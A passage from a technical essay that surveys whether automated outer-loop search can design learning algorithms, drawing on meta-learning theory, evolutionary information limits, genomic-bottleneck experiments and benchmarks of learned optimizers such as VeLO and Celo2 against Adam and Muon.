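Here x* is the new input, θ is the starting weights and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error on the training examples. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, Finn and Levine (2017) proved that one such step suffices if the network is deep enough.

Finn and Levine's proof for a single training example works like a lookup table. It divides the possible inputs into cells and uses one layer for each pairing of a training input's cell with a new input's cell. The layers are set up so that the gradient step puts the training label into the slot for the pair that occurred. A final network reads that slot and returns the prediction the desired learning algorithm would make. Ten black-or-white pixels can form 1,024 different images, so for inputs of that size the construction needs about a million layers. They call the proof "simple, though inefficient" and expect that much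 more efficient ones exist.

With several training examples, the result covers only learning algorithms that ignore the order of the examples. The label must also be recoverable from the slope of the loss. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error doesn't, because if the network first predicts 0, the labels 2 and 200 produce the same slope.

Universality means that a good learning algorithm exists somewhere in the space. The same space also contains every bad one, including those that get worse with more data, and the proof doesn't establish how likely a search is to find one rather than another. Finn and Levine compared MAML with two methods, SNAIL and MetaNet, whose learners take the training data directly as input. All three did about equally well on tasks like those in meta-training, but MAML did better on sine curves with larger amplitudes and different phases, and on stretched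 or slanted handwritten characters. These were small tasks, and the methods are now old, but the results show that searching two spaces with the same theoretical reach can lead to learners that generalize very differently.

The same caution applies to computers built inside neural networks. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues chose a transformer's weights so that it carried out instructions, function calls and conditional branches. *Loom* (2026) lists further examples, including a seven-layer transformer that runs WebAssembly, a low-level language used by web browsers. But people worked out the weights in these constructions, so the constructions don't show that an outer loop scoring learners would ever find such weights.

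### The cost of running what a search finds

Even if a search finds the right algorithm, the result may be very slow. Byrnes begins his argument for this by comparing the instructions that processors carry out. Two computers running differently trained networks of the same architecture carry out almost the same instructions on different numbers. If one computer instead runs a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and the other sorts a list with quicksort, their instructions look completely different.

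He traces this to how the algorithms came about. The Fourier transform and quicksort started as separate source code, and a compiler turned each into a suitable sequence of instructions. The two trained networks share the same source code for "a generic network", so the compiler produces one sequence of instructions that has to work for every setting of the weights.

Byrnes then reverses the two cases to show that the difference doesn't lie in the algorithms themselves. Someone could write both the Fourier transform and quicksort as inputs for the same universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves step by step along a tape. The processors would then do nearly the same thing, and both algorithms would run much more slowly, probably by many orders of magnitude. He also imagines a "superintelligent compiler" that finds a convoluted imitation of random-access memory in the 3 trillion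 weights of a recurrent network. It rewrites the network to use the chip's real memory, and the program runs a billion times faster. He doesn't expect anyone to have such a compiler before AGI.

The billion is only for illustration, but simple cases show where a penalty could come from. To read one cell from a memory of a million by matrix multiplication, a network can multiply the whole memory by a vector that has a 1 in the right place and 0 everywhere else. That takes a million multiplications instead of one lookup. A network that sorts a million items by comparing each with all the others needs about 10¹² comparisons, while a good sorting program needs about 20 million. Chips are unusually fast at matrix arithmetic, which reduces the difference in running time. But even if they did the network's comparisons a thousand times faster, the network would still take 50 times as long as the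 program, and the gap would widen for longer lists.

Byrnes agrees that there is no penalty when the needed calculation happens to suit the network. The update rule of one type of Hopfield network, an older design for storing memories, is equivalent to the attention step in a transformer, so a search through transformers would find it in an efficient form. But he expects an AGI to need several kinds of calculation, and doubts that one processing plan could suit them all. His example is AlphaStar, which combines several types of network with several learning methods.

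The commenter who expected an overhead well below tenfold, given an architecture that suits the hardware, proposed formalizing the question by finding the best fixed circuit for running both a Fourier transform and quicksort, then measuring how much slower it is than a circuit for only one. For two algorithms the overhead can't be more than twofold, since a designer can always put the two circuits side by side, so the question becomes interesting only with three or more.

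Transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering can simulate a word RAM, an idealized computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tokens this takes. Earlier constructions imitated a Turing machine, so a program of t steps could need on the order of t² tokens. The new ones need about t log² t, or t log t if the program avoids multiplication and division. For a program of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 million or 20 million tokens instead of a trillion.

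These results count against the most extreme penalties, but they don't establish the commenter's figure. An overhead of 20 to 400 tokens per instruction is already more than tenfold, and Li and colleagues prove that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable with ordinary tokens. Each token also takes far more computation than one processor instruction, because the whole network has to run and standard attention compares the new token with all the earlier ones. Some of the constructions need a network that gets wider for longer inputs, while the others add a recurrent layer or let the network pass vectors to itself between steps. It is still unknown whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width could do as well.

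The penalty also depends on the construction. When fixed-size transformers imitated a Turing machine in earlier constructions, the number of written steps per machine step grew in proportion to the memory used. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced this to an arbitrarily small power of the memory, if the network has enough layers and attention heads. With a million memory cells and a power of 0.1, a million written steps per machine step become about four, again ignoring constants. But theorists designed that construction, and a search that rewards only correct answers might settle on a much less efficient one.

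Translating a network back into ordinary code doesn't automatically remove the overhead either. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) turns a word-RAM program into a transformer, then turns the transformer into another word-RAM program. The second program gets the right outputs by simulating the transformer rather than by recovering the original algorithm. Byrnes's imagined compiler would have to identify the algorithm the network is running. *Loom* mentions work that extracts executable programs from trained transformers, so this isn't hopeless, but that work is a long way from rewriting trillions of weights.

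Byrnes answered the commenter with the example of a plain LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Tree search has to query a model repeatedly, keep track of its place in an imaginary game, and then go back and update the model. Learning from replayed experience requires a large store of past games. An LSTM can do both in principle, but he thinks it has the wrong kinds of operations for either. Byrnes agrees that researchers would use a better architecture, but he says that this would be people making better learning algorithms, as they have for years. The commenter's low overhead may well be achievable, but if people choose the architecture that achieves it, that choice is part of the scaffold.

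The outer loop can also run fewer trials on the same computing budget when the learners are slow. An outer loop that writes ordinary code would avoid most of this slowness, because a compiler can compile a symbolic rule like any other program. Byrnes says an automated search over assembly code, the instructions closest to what the processor executes, would solve the problem, but he doesn't think it's feasible.

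## What biological evolution shows

Evolution is the only search known to have produced a general learner. Each animal's life is an inner loop, in which its brain learns, and natural selection is the outer loop, which changes the genome over generations. Since humans designed no part of this process, evolution proves that a search can do all of the design if it has enough resources. People disagree about how much this applies to building AI.

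### The genome and the brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, or two bits, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neocortex has 100 trillion or more synapses (the connections between neurons). Byrnes infers from this contrast, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that people learn all or almost all of their knowledge within a lifetime. Only a fraction of the genome could encode knowledge, and if a brain stores far more information than even the whole genome can hold, most of that information must come from experience.

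Byrnes later added a correction, because the number of synapses is not the amount of stored information. For example, 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks the conclusion holds under extremely conservative assumptions, which he doesn't state. The genome could supply at least half of what an adult brain stores only if the brain stored at most 12 billion bits, or about one bit for every 8,000 synapses.

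*Lost in translation* makes the opposite criticism of the synapse count, that it may be too low. A common estimate of about 10¹⁴ bits in the brain before birth assumes one bit per synapse, but a synapse might encode more, and neurons might differ in more than their connections. Even this estimate is more than 10,000 times what the genome can hold, so the paper concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. But the regular grid is a problem for this argument too, because a short rule could give everyone the same 100 trillion synapses.

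### How fast selection adds information

Biologists have also asked how fast selection can add information to a genome. Motoo Kimura published a limit in 1961, and Robert Worden published another in 1995. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why both were too strict. They define the cost of selection as

C = Σ x w log₂ w

The sum is over all genotypes, where x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its expected number of offspring relative to the average. If half of the young die because of their genes, the other half have w = 2, and the sum is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

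In the older work, the information gained per generation could not exceed this cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he wrote that if half of all children die, the gene pool gains at most one bit per generation. Worden expected much less, typically a small fraction of a bit.

A variant's starting frequency also matters. Spreading a variant from half the population to all of it is worth one bit, while spreading a new mutation from one copy in 10,000 is worth about 13. *Substitution load revisited* notes that starting frequency is also the main factor in an older limit by J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined existing variants becoming useful when the environment changed.

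David MacKay showed that sexual reproduction can raise the rate far above one bit per generation. In his model, a genome has G sites, and fitness is the number of sites with the right value. If variation comes from mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, because most mutations to an already good genome make it worse. When two parents mix their genomes, their children's fitness varies by something like √G sites but is no lower on average. Keeping the fitter half can therefore gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or around 10,000 bits for a genome with 100 million sites.

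This is compatible with the counting bound, because a generation contains many lifetimes and each one provides feedback. Hledík and colleagues prove a general limit that takes the number of lifetimes into account:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection picks for each child, so k is 2 for sexual reproduction. "Information" means how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from what they would be without it. The factor N comes from selection's ability to influence the choice of every parent. Kimura's and Worden's limits fit the extreme case in which only carriers of one mutation reproduce, so the mutation spreads through the whole population in a single generation. Weak selection on many sites can gain up to N times as much information from the same total amount of selection.

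In one example, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits over a million generations, which is a tenth of the genome's capacity. Under the older limit, the same cost would allow only 30,000 bits over the same period. They think it unlikely that evolution came close to 600 million bits, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

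Even at that limit, evolution gets 0.06 bits of information from each lifetime, and the million generations contain ten billion lifetimes. A laboratory that got the same amount from each of 60,000 training runs would have 3,600 bits. Evolution is therefore weak evidence that an outer loop can do much with few runs. An artificial search can get more from each run, but evolution doesn't show how much more.

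Weak selection, the efficient kind, also spreads information thinly across the genome. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each and found that weak selection maintained 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit per site. An outer loop that worked this way could produce a design that is hard to understand, because each part would hold little information.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

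A small genome can produce impressive abilities without learning. Soon after birth, a spider can build a web and a whale can swim. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) examines how this is possible. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, which is enough to list every connection between its 302 neurons. That list takes about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it includes the strength of each connection. A similar list for the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, far more than the human genome can hold, so the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain instead. Anthony Zador, one of the paper's authors, called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019.

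An artificial version uses two networks. The larger one performs a task and represents the brain, and the smaller one represents the genome. The smaller network takes the labels of two neurons in the larger one and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the whole larger network.

Training alternates between the two networks. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task. The small network then trains to reproduce the resulting weights, which it can only do approximately because it has far fewer parameters. Its approximation becomes the large network's new starting point, and the cycle repeats. The digit-recognition experiment used 500 cycles. The final score is how well the large network performs with the weights the small network produces, without further training.

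The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a version of the large network that started at 94% accuracy. With 613 parameters, the starting accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave a starting accuracy of 76%, compared with 89% after full training. For the video game BeamRider, starting performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

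Compression sometimes helped with new tasks. On house numbers, a network generated from the compressed version of weights trained on photographs learned as quickly as one with all the original weights. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, and the uncompressed version after 4.8. But a network compressed for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one starting from random weights.

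These results weaken the inference that a brain built from a small genome must have little innate ability. They provide less evidence about whether an outer loop can design a learning algorithm. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the compressed networks started at a higher level than random ones but then improved along the same path. People had chosen the architecture, and gradient descent did the learning throughout. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that using trained weights to change the genome is Lamarckian, meaning offspring inherit what their parents learned. They consider this biologically unrealistic but argue that the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution.

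Later work has extended the idea to recurrent networks. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network generates the weights of a modular recurrent network. The tasks include judging whether a count is odd or even and comparing a stimulus with an earlier one. The generated networks did as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome encodes a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value.

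An experiment that put the learning rule itself through the bottleneck would bear more directly on the dispute. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) does this with an outer loop that evolves a small set of rules for how a large network's connections change. According to the paper, an earlier method, which gave similar connections the same rule and then evolved the shared rules again, takes more computation and is harder to scale up. Shuvaev and colleagues list evolving the learning rules and the wiring together as a possible extension of their work.

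The bottleneck may also explain why evolution produced learners. Byrnes points out that the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. A search that can supply terabytes of knowledge may therefore never produce a good learner. The genome can't hold that much, so a brain has to learn in order to understand the world. AI developers could impose a similar limit, but that alone would not be enough to produce good learners. Shuvaev and colleagues scored their small genomes on starting performance, so their outer loop did not reward faster learning.

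### Engineers in evolution's place

Clune and Byrnes agree that evolution designed the brain from scratch. But while Clune takes this as support for automating the whole design, Byrnes doesn't expect AI developers to work that way. He proposes a different analogy, "genome = code":

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running an agent |
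| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because engineers have taken its place by writing the code. Byrnes cites flying machines and walking robots as precedents. Their builders took ideas from animals, studied the underlying principles and tested prototypes, but didn't breed thousands of generations of wings or legs.

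One commenter replied that machine learning differs from those fields because it already relies on enormous automated searches. The commenter argued that trained systems had improved massively while the training algorithms had changed very little. Byrnes accepted that machine learning researchers are more likely than roboticists to try an evolution-like approach, but said that training algorithms had also changed in important ways, again citing the transformer.

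Another commenter suggested adding evolution back to the table as a new top row. It would pair genomes evolving over millions of generations with code libraries evolving over thousands of days, as better code wins out in the market and among researchers. This makes the research community the outer loop. The comparison is reasonable, but people propose and understand most of the changes in that loop, so it doesn't show that an automated search would do as well.

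The table also doesn't settle how much detail the source code has to contain. The commenter who expected outer loops to shape the large-scale structure of networks thought people might supply a few big modules, but an outer loop would determine much more of the structure inside them, comparable to the hundreds of regions in a human brain. Byrnes replied with his guess of hundreds or low thousands of bits, and compared the job to choosing filter sizes in an image network.

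Naming one of 180 regions takes about 7.5 bits, so if each region needs one source of input and one target to predict, specifying the wiring takes about 2,700 bits. This is within the range he guessed, but it assumes that all regions run the same learning algorithm and differ only in their connections and a few settings. If each region needs its own mechanism, the total could be far higher. We can't use the speed limits to decide between these possibilities, because even at 0.03 bits per generation, a million generations could supply 2,700 bits.

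### The gap between the loops

Quintin Pope questions the comparison with evolution for a different reason. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. He attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution, in which the inner loop took vastly more steps than the outer loop but its results were lost at the end of each lifetime.

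Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. What the brain learned is lost at death, and only the genome carries over. Human culture avoids some of this loss by passing knowledge on directly. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a brain learns survives this way, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

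He thinks AI developers would have no reason to build such a gap into their systems. Given a fixed computing budget, the best approach known when he wrote was to train one large model rather than millions of small ones with slightly different designs. He doubted that all the tuning for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, had used as much computation as its final training run. On this view, evolution's success with billions of restarted learners is little evidence of what a laboratory would do, even if the same method could work in principle.

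One reply under the essay points to language models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models can take many reasoning steps between weight updates, so the commenter suggested that they largely meet Pope's conditions for an evolution-like gap. Another commenter disagreed. Training can use the contents of the reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genome. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next instead of starting over. And a chain of 100,000 tokens has about 12,000 times fewer steps than Pope's estimate for one brain.

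An artificial outer loop could avoid evolution's waste by keeping what its learners have learned. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested letting the search copy parts of a trained brain into its offspring. Byrnes replied that the search would first have to distinguish the parts that held knowledge from those that belonged to the learning algorithm, and that mistakes could leave parts of the algorithm stuck in a bad state. Shuvaev and colleagues didn't face this problem because they had already decided that the weights would hold the knowledge and that gradient descent would do the learning.

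## Experiments with learned optimizers

In the experiments with artificial genomes, the outer loop chose a network's starting weights and left all later learning to gradient descent. With a learned optimizer, the outer loop also shapes the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Between 2022 and 2026, the computation needed to train a useful learned optimizer fell from thousands of chip-months to a few hours, either because the search got much better or because people took over more of the design.

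### From slopes to updates

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used an LSTM as the optimizer. For each weight separately, the LSTM took in the gradient and returned a change to the weight. These learned optimizers beat general-purpose hand-designed ones on the kinds of tasks used in meta-training, such as training small neural networks and restyling images. They also worked on new tasks with a similar structure.

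Many later designs use a plain network with no memory of its own, and keep the memory in running averages that people define. For a weight with slope g, the program updates two kinds of average at every step:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

v ← γv + (1 − γ)g²

The first tracks the slope's recent direction, and the second tracks its usual size. A typical design keeps three versions of m, with β set to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which average the slope over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. It also averages the squared slopes over each row and column of a weight matrix.

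Adam uses the same ingredients. Its step is close to the learning rate times m/√v. Suppose one weight's slope is always 0.1, while another's alternates between 1 and −1. With β = 0.9, the first weight's m and √v both settle at 0.1, while the second's m alternates between about 0.05 and −0.05 and its √v settles at 1. Adam therefore moves the first weight about 19 times as far per step, even though its slope is a tenth the size.

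A learned optimizer replaces the formula m/√v with a network. One common baseline takes 39 numbers for each weight. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, list them: the slope, the weight's current value, the running averages, various combinations of these, and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed. Three of the combinations are m/√v, one for each version of m. So people have already given the network something very close to Adam's answer, and a network that merely copied one of its inputs would behave much like Adam. The baseline network returns a direction d and a magnitude s for each weight, and the program applies

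θ ← θ − 0.001 × d × e^(0.001s)

The same small network runs once for every weight, so an optimizer meta-trained on tiny models can also run on a model with a billion weights, though it may not work well there.

Recent projects meta-train the network with evolution strategies, scoring each perturbed copy by the loss of the learners it trains. Most use persistent evolution strategies, which can update the network after short segments of a training run.

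### VeLO and its re-test

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the largest attempt to learn an optimizer for general use. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) over four weeks, on up to 4,000 chips. The tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. Each update of the outer loop combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. The outer loop trained every model to the end before scoring it, because the goal was to minimise the final training loss.

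Meta-learning determined an unusually large share of the VeLO optimizer. For each weight matrix, an LSTM with 512 units takes summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed as input. It then generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the matrix's individual entries. Users set only the planned number of steps, not a learning rate or schedule, so VeLO had to learn its own schedule. Its steps grew at the start of training and shrank towards the end, as in many hand-written schedules, although the researchers hadn't encoded either pattern. Step sizes differed by up to a factor of a million across tasks and weight matrices.

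VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on about 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a stronger hand-designed optimizer. But one chip could train each model in under an hour, and the tasks resembled the meta-training tasks.

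Metz and colleagues also found that VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, training became unstable, and VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter of the data per step. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

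A year later, in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. The tasks were classifying photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on adverts and predicting properties of molecules. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings and measured how long each took to reach a target.

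Adam reached all four targets for training loss in the allowed time, and VeLO reached one. On validation data, which the learner doesn't train on, VeLO reached three of four targets, while no hand-designed optimizer reached more than two. That result still counts, but Rezk and colleagues plausibly suggest that it was partly an accident. Some of the tasks reward stopping early, and VeLO fits the training data less thoroughly and completes fewer steps in the same time.

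They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. When they set its planned number of steps to the most that would fit into the time limit, it reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for adverts. When they set it to 75% of that number, the outcome was reversed. So the best setting depends on the task.

Four workloads are too few for a general ranking. In an earlier comparison by Metz and colleagues, VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam's training loss on five of six MLCommons workloads. Rezk and colleagues think Adam's learning-rate schedule may have been less effective in that comparison than in their own. Either way, the computation used to meta-train VeLO is justified only if the optimizer saves computation on many new tasks. Its advantage was much less reliable on tasks unlike those in meta-training.

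### Celo2

In February 2026, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reported much better behaviour on large models after almost no meta-training. Its meta-training used four image-classification tasks (handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and house numbers), with all images shrunk to 8×8 pixels, and took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ.

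The outer loop made 100,000 updates, each after 50 training steps on eight tasks in parallel. That is 40 million training steps, equivalent to roughly 60,000 complete inner loops, since the training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues kept the inner loops fast by making them tiny, and relied on the rule to work at a completely different scale.

Celo2 generalized surprisingly well beyond its meta-training tasks. It trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest is about a million times bigger than the meta-training tasks, yet training was stable and reached a lower loss than with AdamW (a widely used variant of Adam) or VeLO. That model was trained on half as much text as the usual guideline recommends. Celo2 also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest meta-training run, and reached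 VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, Celo2 did about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores. According to the Celo2 paper, VeLO failed to generalize beyond tasks with 600 million parameters.

Most of Celo2, however, is ordinary human-written code:

| Line of the algorithm | What it does | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updates the running averages | People |
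| 2–3 | Sets up the output and goes through the weight matrices | People |
| 4 | Computes and rescales the inputs for each weight | People |
| 5 | Runs a small network that proposes a change for each weight | The outer loop |
| 6 | Orthogonalizes each matrix of proposed changes | People |
| 7 | Divides the changes by their root mean square | People |
| 8 | Applies the learning rate and weight decay, then changes the weights | People |
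| 9–10 | Collects and returns the results | People |

In the main version, AdamW also handles the weights outside the hidden-layer matrices, such as a language model's table of word representations. The outer loop trains only the few hundred weights of the network in line 5.

Line 6 comes from Muon, an optimizer that people designed in 2024. A matrix of proposed changes pushes a layer in several directions at once, usually some much harder than others. Orthogonalization makes all the pushes about equally strong. The code does this approximately, by applying the following formula five times to the strength x of every direction:

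x ← 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Two directions with strengths 0.5 and 0.1 end up at about 0.77 and 0.71. (The program applies the formula through matrix multiplications, so it never has to work out the directions themselves.)

Line 7 then fixes the overall size of the update, so the weights would change by the same amount even if the network doubled all its outputs. Together, lines 6 and 7 discard most of what the network might have learned about how far to move the weights, and keep mainly the directions.

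The user sets the distance in line 8 through the learning rate. The best value found was 0.000464 for the smallest language model and 0.00002 for the largest, a 23-fold difference. VeLO set its own step sizes, which may be one reason it failed on large models. Moudgil and colleagues say an earlier version of Celo failed to generalize to large tasks because it learned the schedule as well as the update rule.

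### What each part contributes

Moudgil and colleagues tested many of these choices on a simpler version that had no orthogonalization and didn't use AdamW for any weights. They meta-trained a separate optimizer for most of the variants, then used each to train the language model with 30 million parameters. Lower losses are better:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| Meta-trained without random rescaling of the tasks | 4.417 |
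| 4 units per layer in the learned network instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 units per layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |
| No output rescaling (line 7) | 3.961 |
| Output rescaling only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
| Longer memory for squared slopes (γ = 0.999 instead of 0.95) | 3.893 |

Random rescaling made the largest difference. During meta-training, the program multiplies the learner's weights by a random factor, typically between 0.001 and 1,000, so the optimizer is trained on slopes of many sizes even though there are only four tasks. This step is not part of the finished algorithm. Output rescaling helped only when it was also present during meta-training, which suggests that the network has to learn its rule with the human-written lines already in place. Using larger networks for the learned part gave slightly worse results than the default.

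Moudgil and colleagues give learning curves for orthogonalization and AdamW from the language model with 124 million parameters. Each improved training even when added after meta-training, and helped more when included from the start. Because of orthogonalization, Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam because it keeps more running averages.

The outer loop used only tiny images, but the choices in the table also drew on information about language models. People compared designs by how well they trained a language model and kept the best. For example, they used γ = 0.95 because it worked best there and is standard in recent language-model training. In doing this, people were running a second, slower outer loop. This doesn't explain how a rule learned from images could work on language at all, but it means Celo2's design was informed by the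 kind of task it would face.

The most informative test compares Muon with a variant of Celo2 that differs only in the input to line 6. The variant orthogonalizes the learned network's output instead of a running average of the slopes. The comparison therefore tests the effect of replacing the only learned part with one line of human arithmetic. On the language model with 124 million parameters, the variant finished at 3.35588 and Muon at 3.35636. Default Celo2 finished at 3.36785, slightly worse than Muon.

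A difference of 0.0005 is probably too small to mean anything. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives margins of about ±0.008 for losses on models of the same size, though in a different set-up. Nearly all of the measurable advantage over older optimizers at this scale could therefore come from the hand-written code. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, so the learned rule isn't simply a copy of Muon's average, but it hadn't clearly beaten that average by the end.

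The comparison with AdamW is also less clear than it looks. AdamW averages squared slopes too, but the baseline's memory setting for that average was 0.999, while Celo2's was 0.95. In the table, this choice alone changed the simpler Celo2's loss by 0.08. AdamW might not have gained as much from 0.95, and Moudgil and colleagues did draw on earlier, more extensive searches for AdamW's learning rates. Still, the comparison would be more convincing if both optimizers had used the better-known setting.

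### Longer runs and expert guidance

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 by changing its meta-training without changing the form of the rule. They note that learned optimizers often do worse than comparable hand-designed ones, and they attribute part of this to starting every inner loop from random weights. Meta-training then repeatedly covers the beginning of training, which the optimizer soon handles well, and rarely reaches the later stages where learned optimizers tend to fail.

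The ELO method saves the learner's state from when its loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or the loss rose. The next run has an 80% chance of resuming from that state. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a chain of resumed runs can go much further. When the chance of resuming was 90%, the longest chain reached step 91,221.

On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the outer loop met difficult late stages before it had a usable rule. Huang and colleagues therefore added an expert, a hand-designed optimizer for the network to imitate. At every step, the expert and the learned optimizer each propose new weights, and the program mixes them:

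new weights = (1 − α) × expert's proposal + α × learned proposal

The same α weights the outer loop's objective:

meta-loss = (1 − α) × imitation loss + α × task loss

The weight on the task loss rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, so the network starts by copying the expert and ends by minimising the task loss alone. The imitation loss puts 70% of its weight on matching the direction of the expert's step and 30% on matching its size. Adam was the best expert for the older network with 39 inputs. Muon was the best for Celo2, probably because Celo2 already contained Muon's orthogonalization and could imitate Muon more easily.

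All versions needed under 7 hours on one H100 GPU. On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 trained with ELO reached lower losses than AdamW and Muon. With 1.3 billion parameters it still improved on ordinary Celo2, but Muon reached the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. In two tests on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the accuracies were:

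| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Older learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Older learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The learned optimizers needed more heavily altered training images than AdamW to do this well, and the researchers tuned the amount of alteration separately for each method. They did not include Muon in this test.

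People again corrected the search based on its intended use. Huang and colleagues tested different probabilities of resuming on a small image task, and 10% gave the lowest loss. Higher values worked better on the language model with 124 million parameters, so they chose 80%. An outer loop scored only on small images would have selected a value too low for the language model.

### How hand-designed optimizers have fared

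AdamW is no longer the best hand-designed optimizer for every purpose, so beating it is less impressive than it was in 2022. AlgoPerf, a competition based on MLCommons workloads, measures how quickly training algorithms reach fixed targets on identical hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the first round had 18 submissions from 10 teams. Hand-designed optimizers won both categories. Distributed Shampoo won the one in which entrants could specify a range of settings to try. It takes into account relationships between the slopes for different weights, whereas Adam rescales each slope separately. Schedule-Free AdamW won the category for algorithms that need no tuning, which was the original goal of VeLO.

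*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports results on an updated AlgoPerf that includes a new language-modelling task. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up's settings made it effectively equivalent to AdamW, so AdamW remains hard to beat across varied tasks.

The strongest alternatives to AdamW for training language models are hand-designed methods, such as Muon, that treat a weight matrix as a whole. In the comparison that gave the margins of ±0.008, AdamW's final losses were 3.370, 3.040 and 2.847 for models with 124, 350 and 760 million parameters. Muon's losses were 0.04 to 0.06 lower than AdamW's, and those of SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, were about 0.01 lower than Muon's. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon beat tuned AdamW by 0.03 to 0.20 when training models with 60 million parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and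 Beyond* (2026) includes a test on a much larger architecture, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which a version of SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon for most of the run.

These gains look smaller in careful comparisons than in the papers that introduced the methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and finds speed-ups over AdamW very different from those in earlier work. SOAP's speed-up was 1.2 to 1.3 times, close to the claimed 1.4. Earlier reports of Muon's speed-up ranged from 1.1 times to 2 times or more, and one of the high figures came from a comparison that gave AdamW an unusually low learning rate. In the sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Muon needed about 10% less training text on models with 1.2 billion parameters, and a newer hand-designed variant, MuonH, needed 20–30% less.

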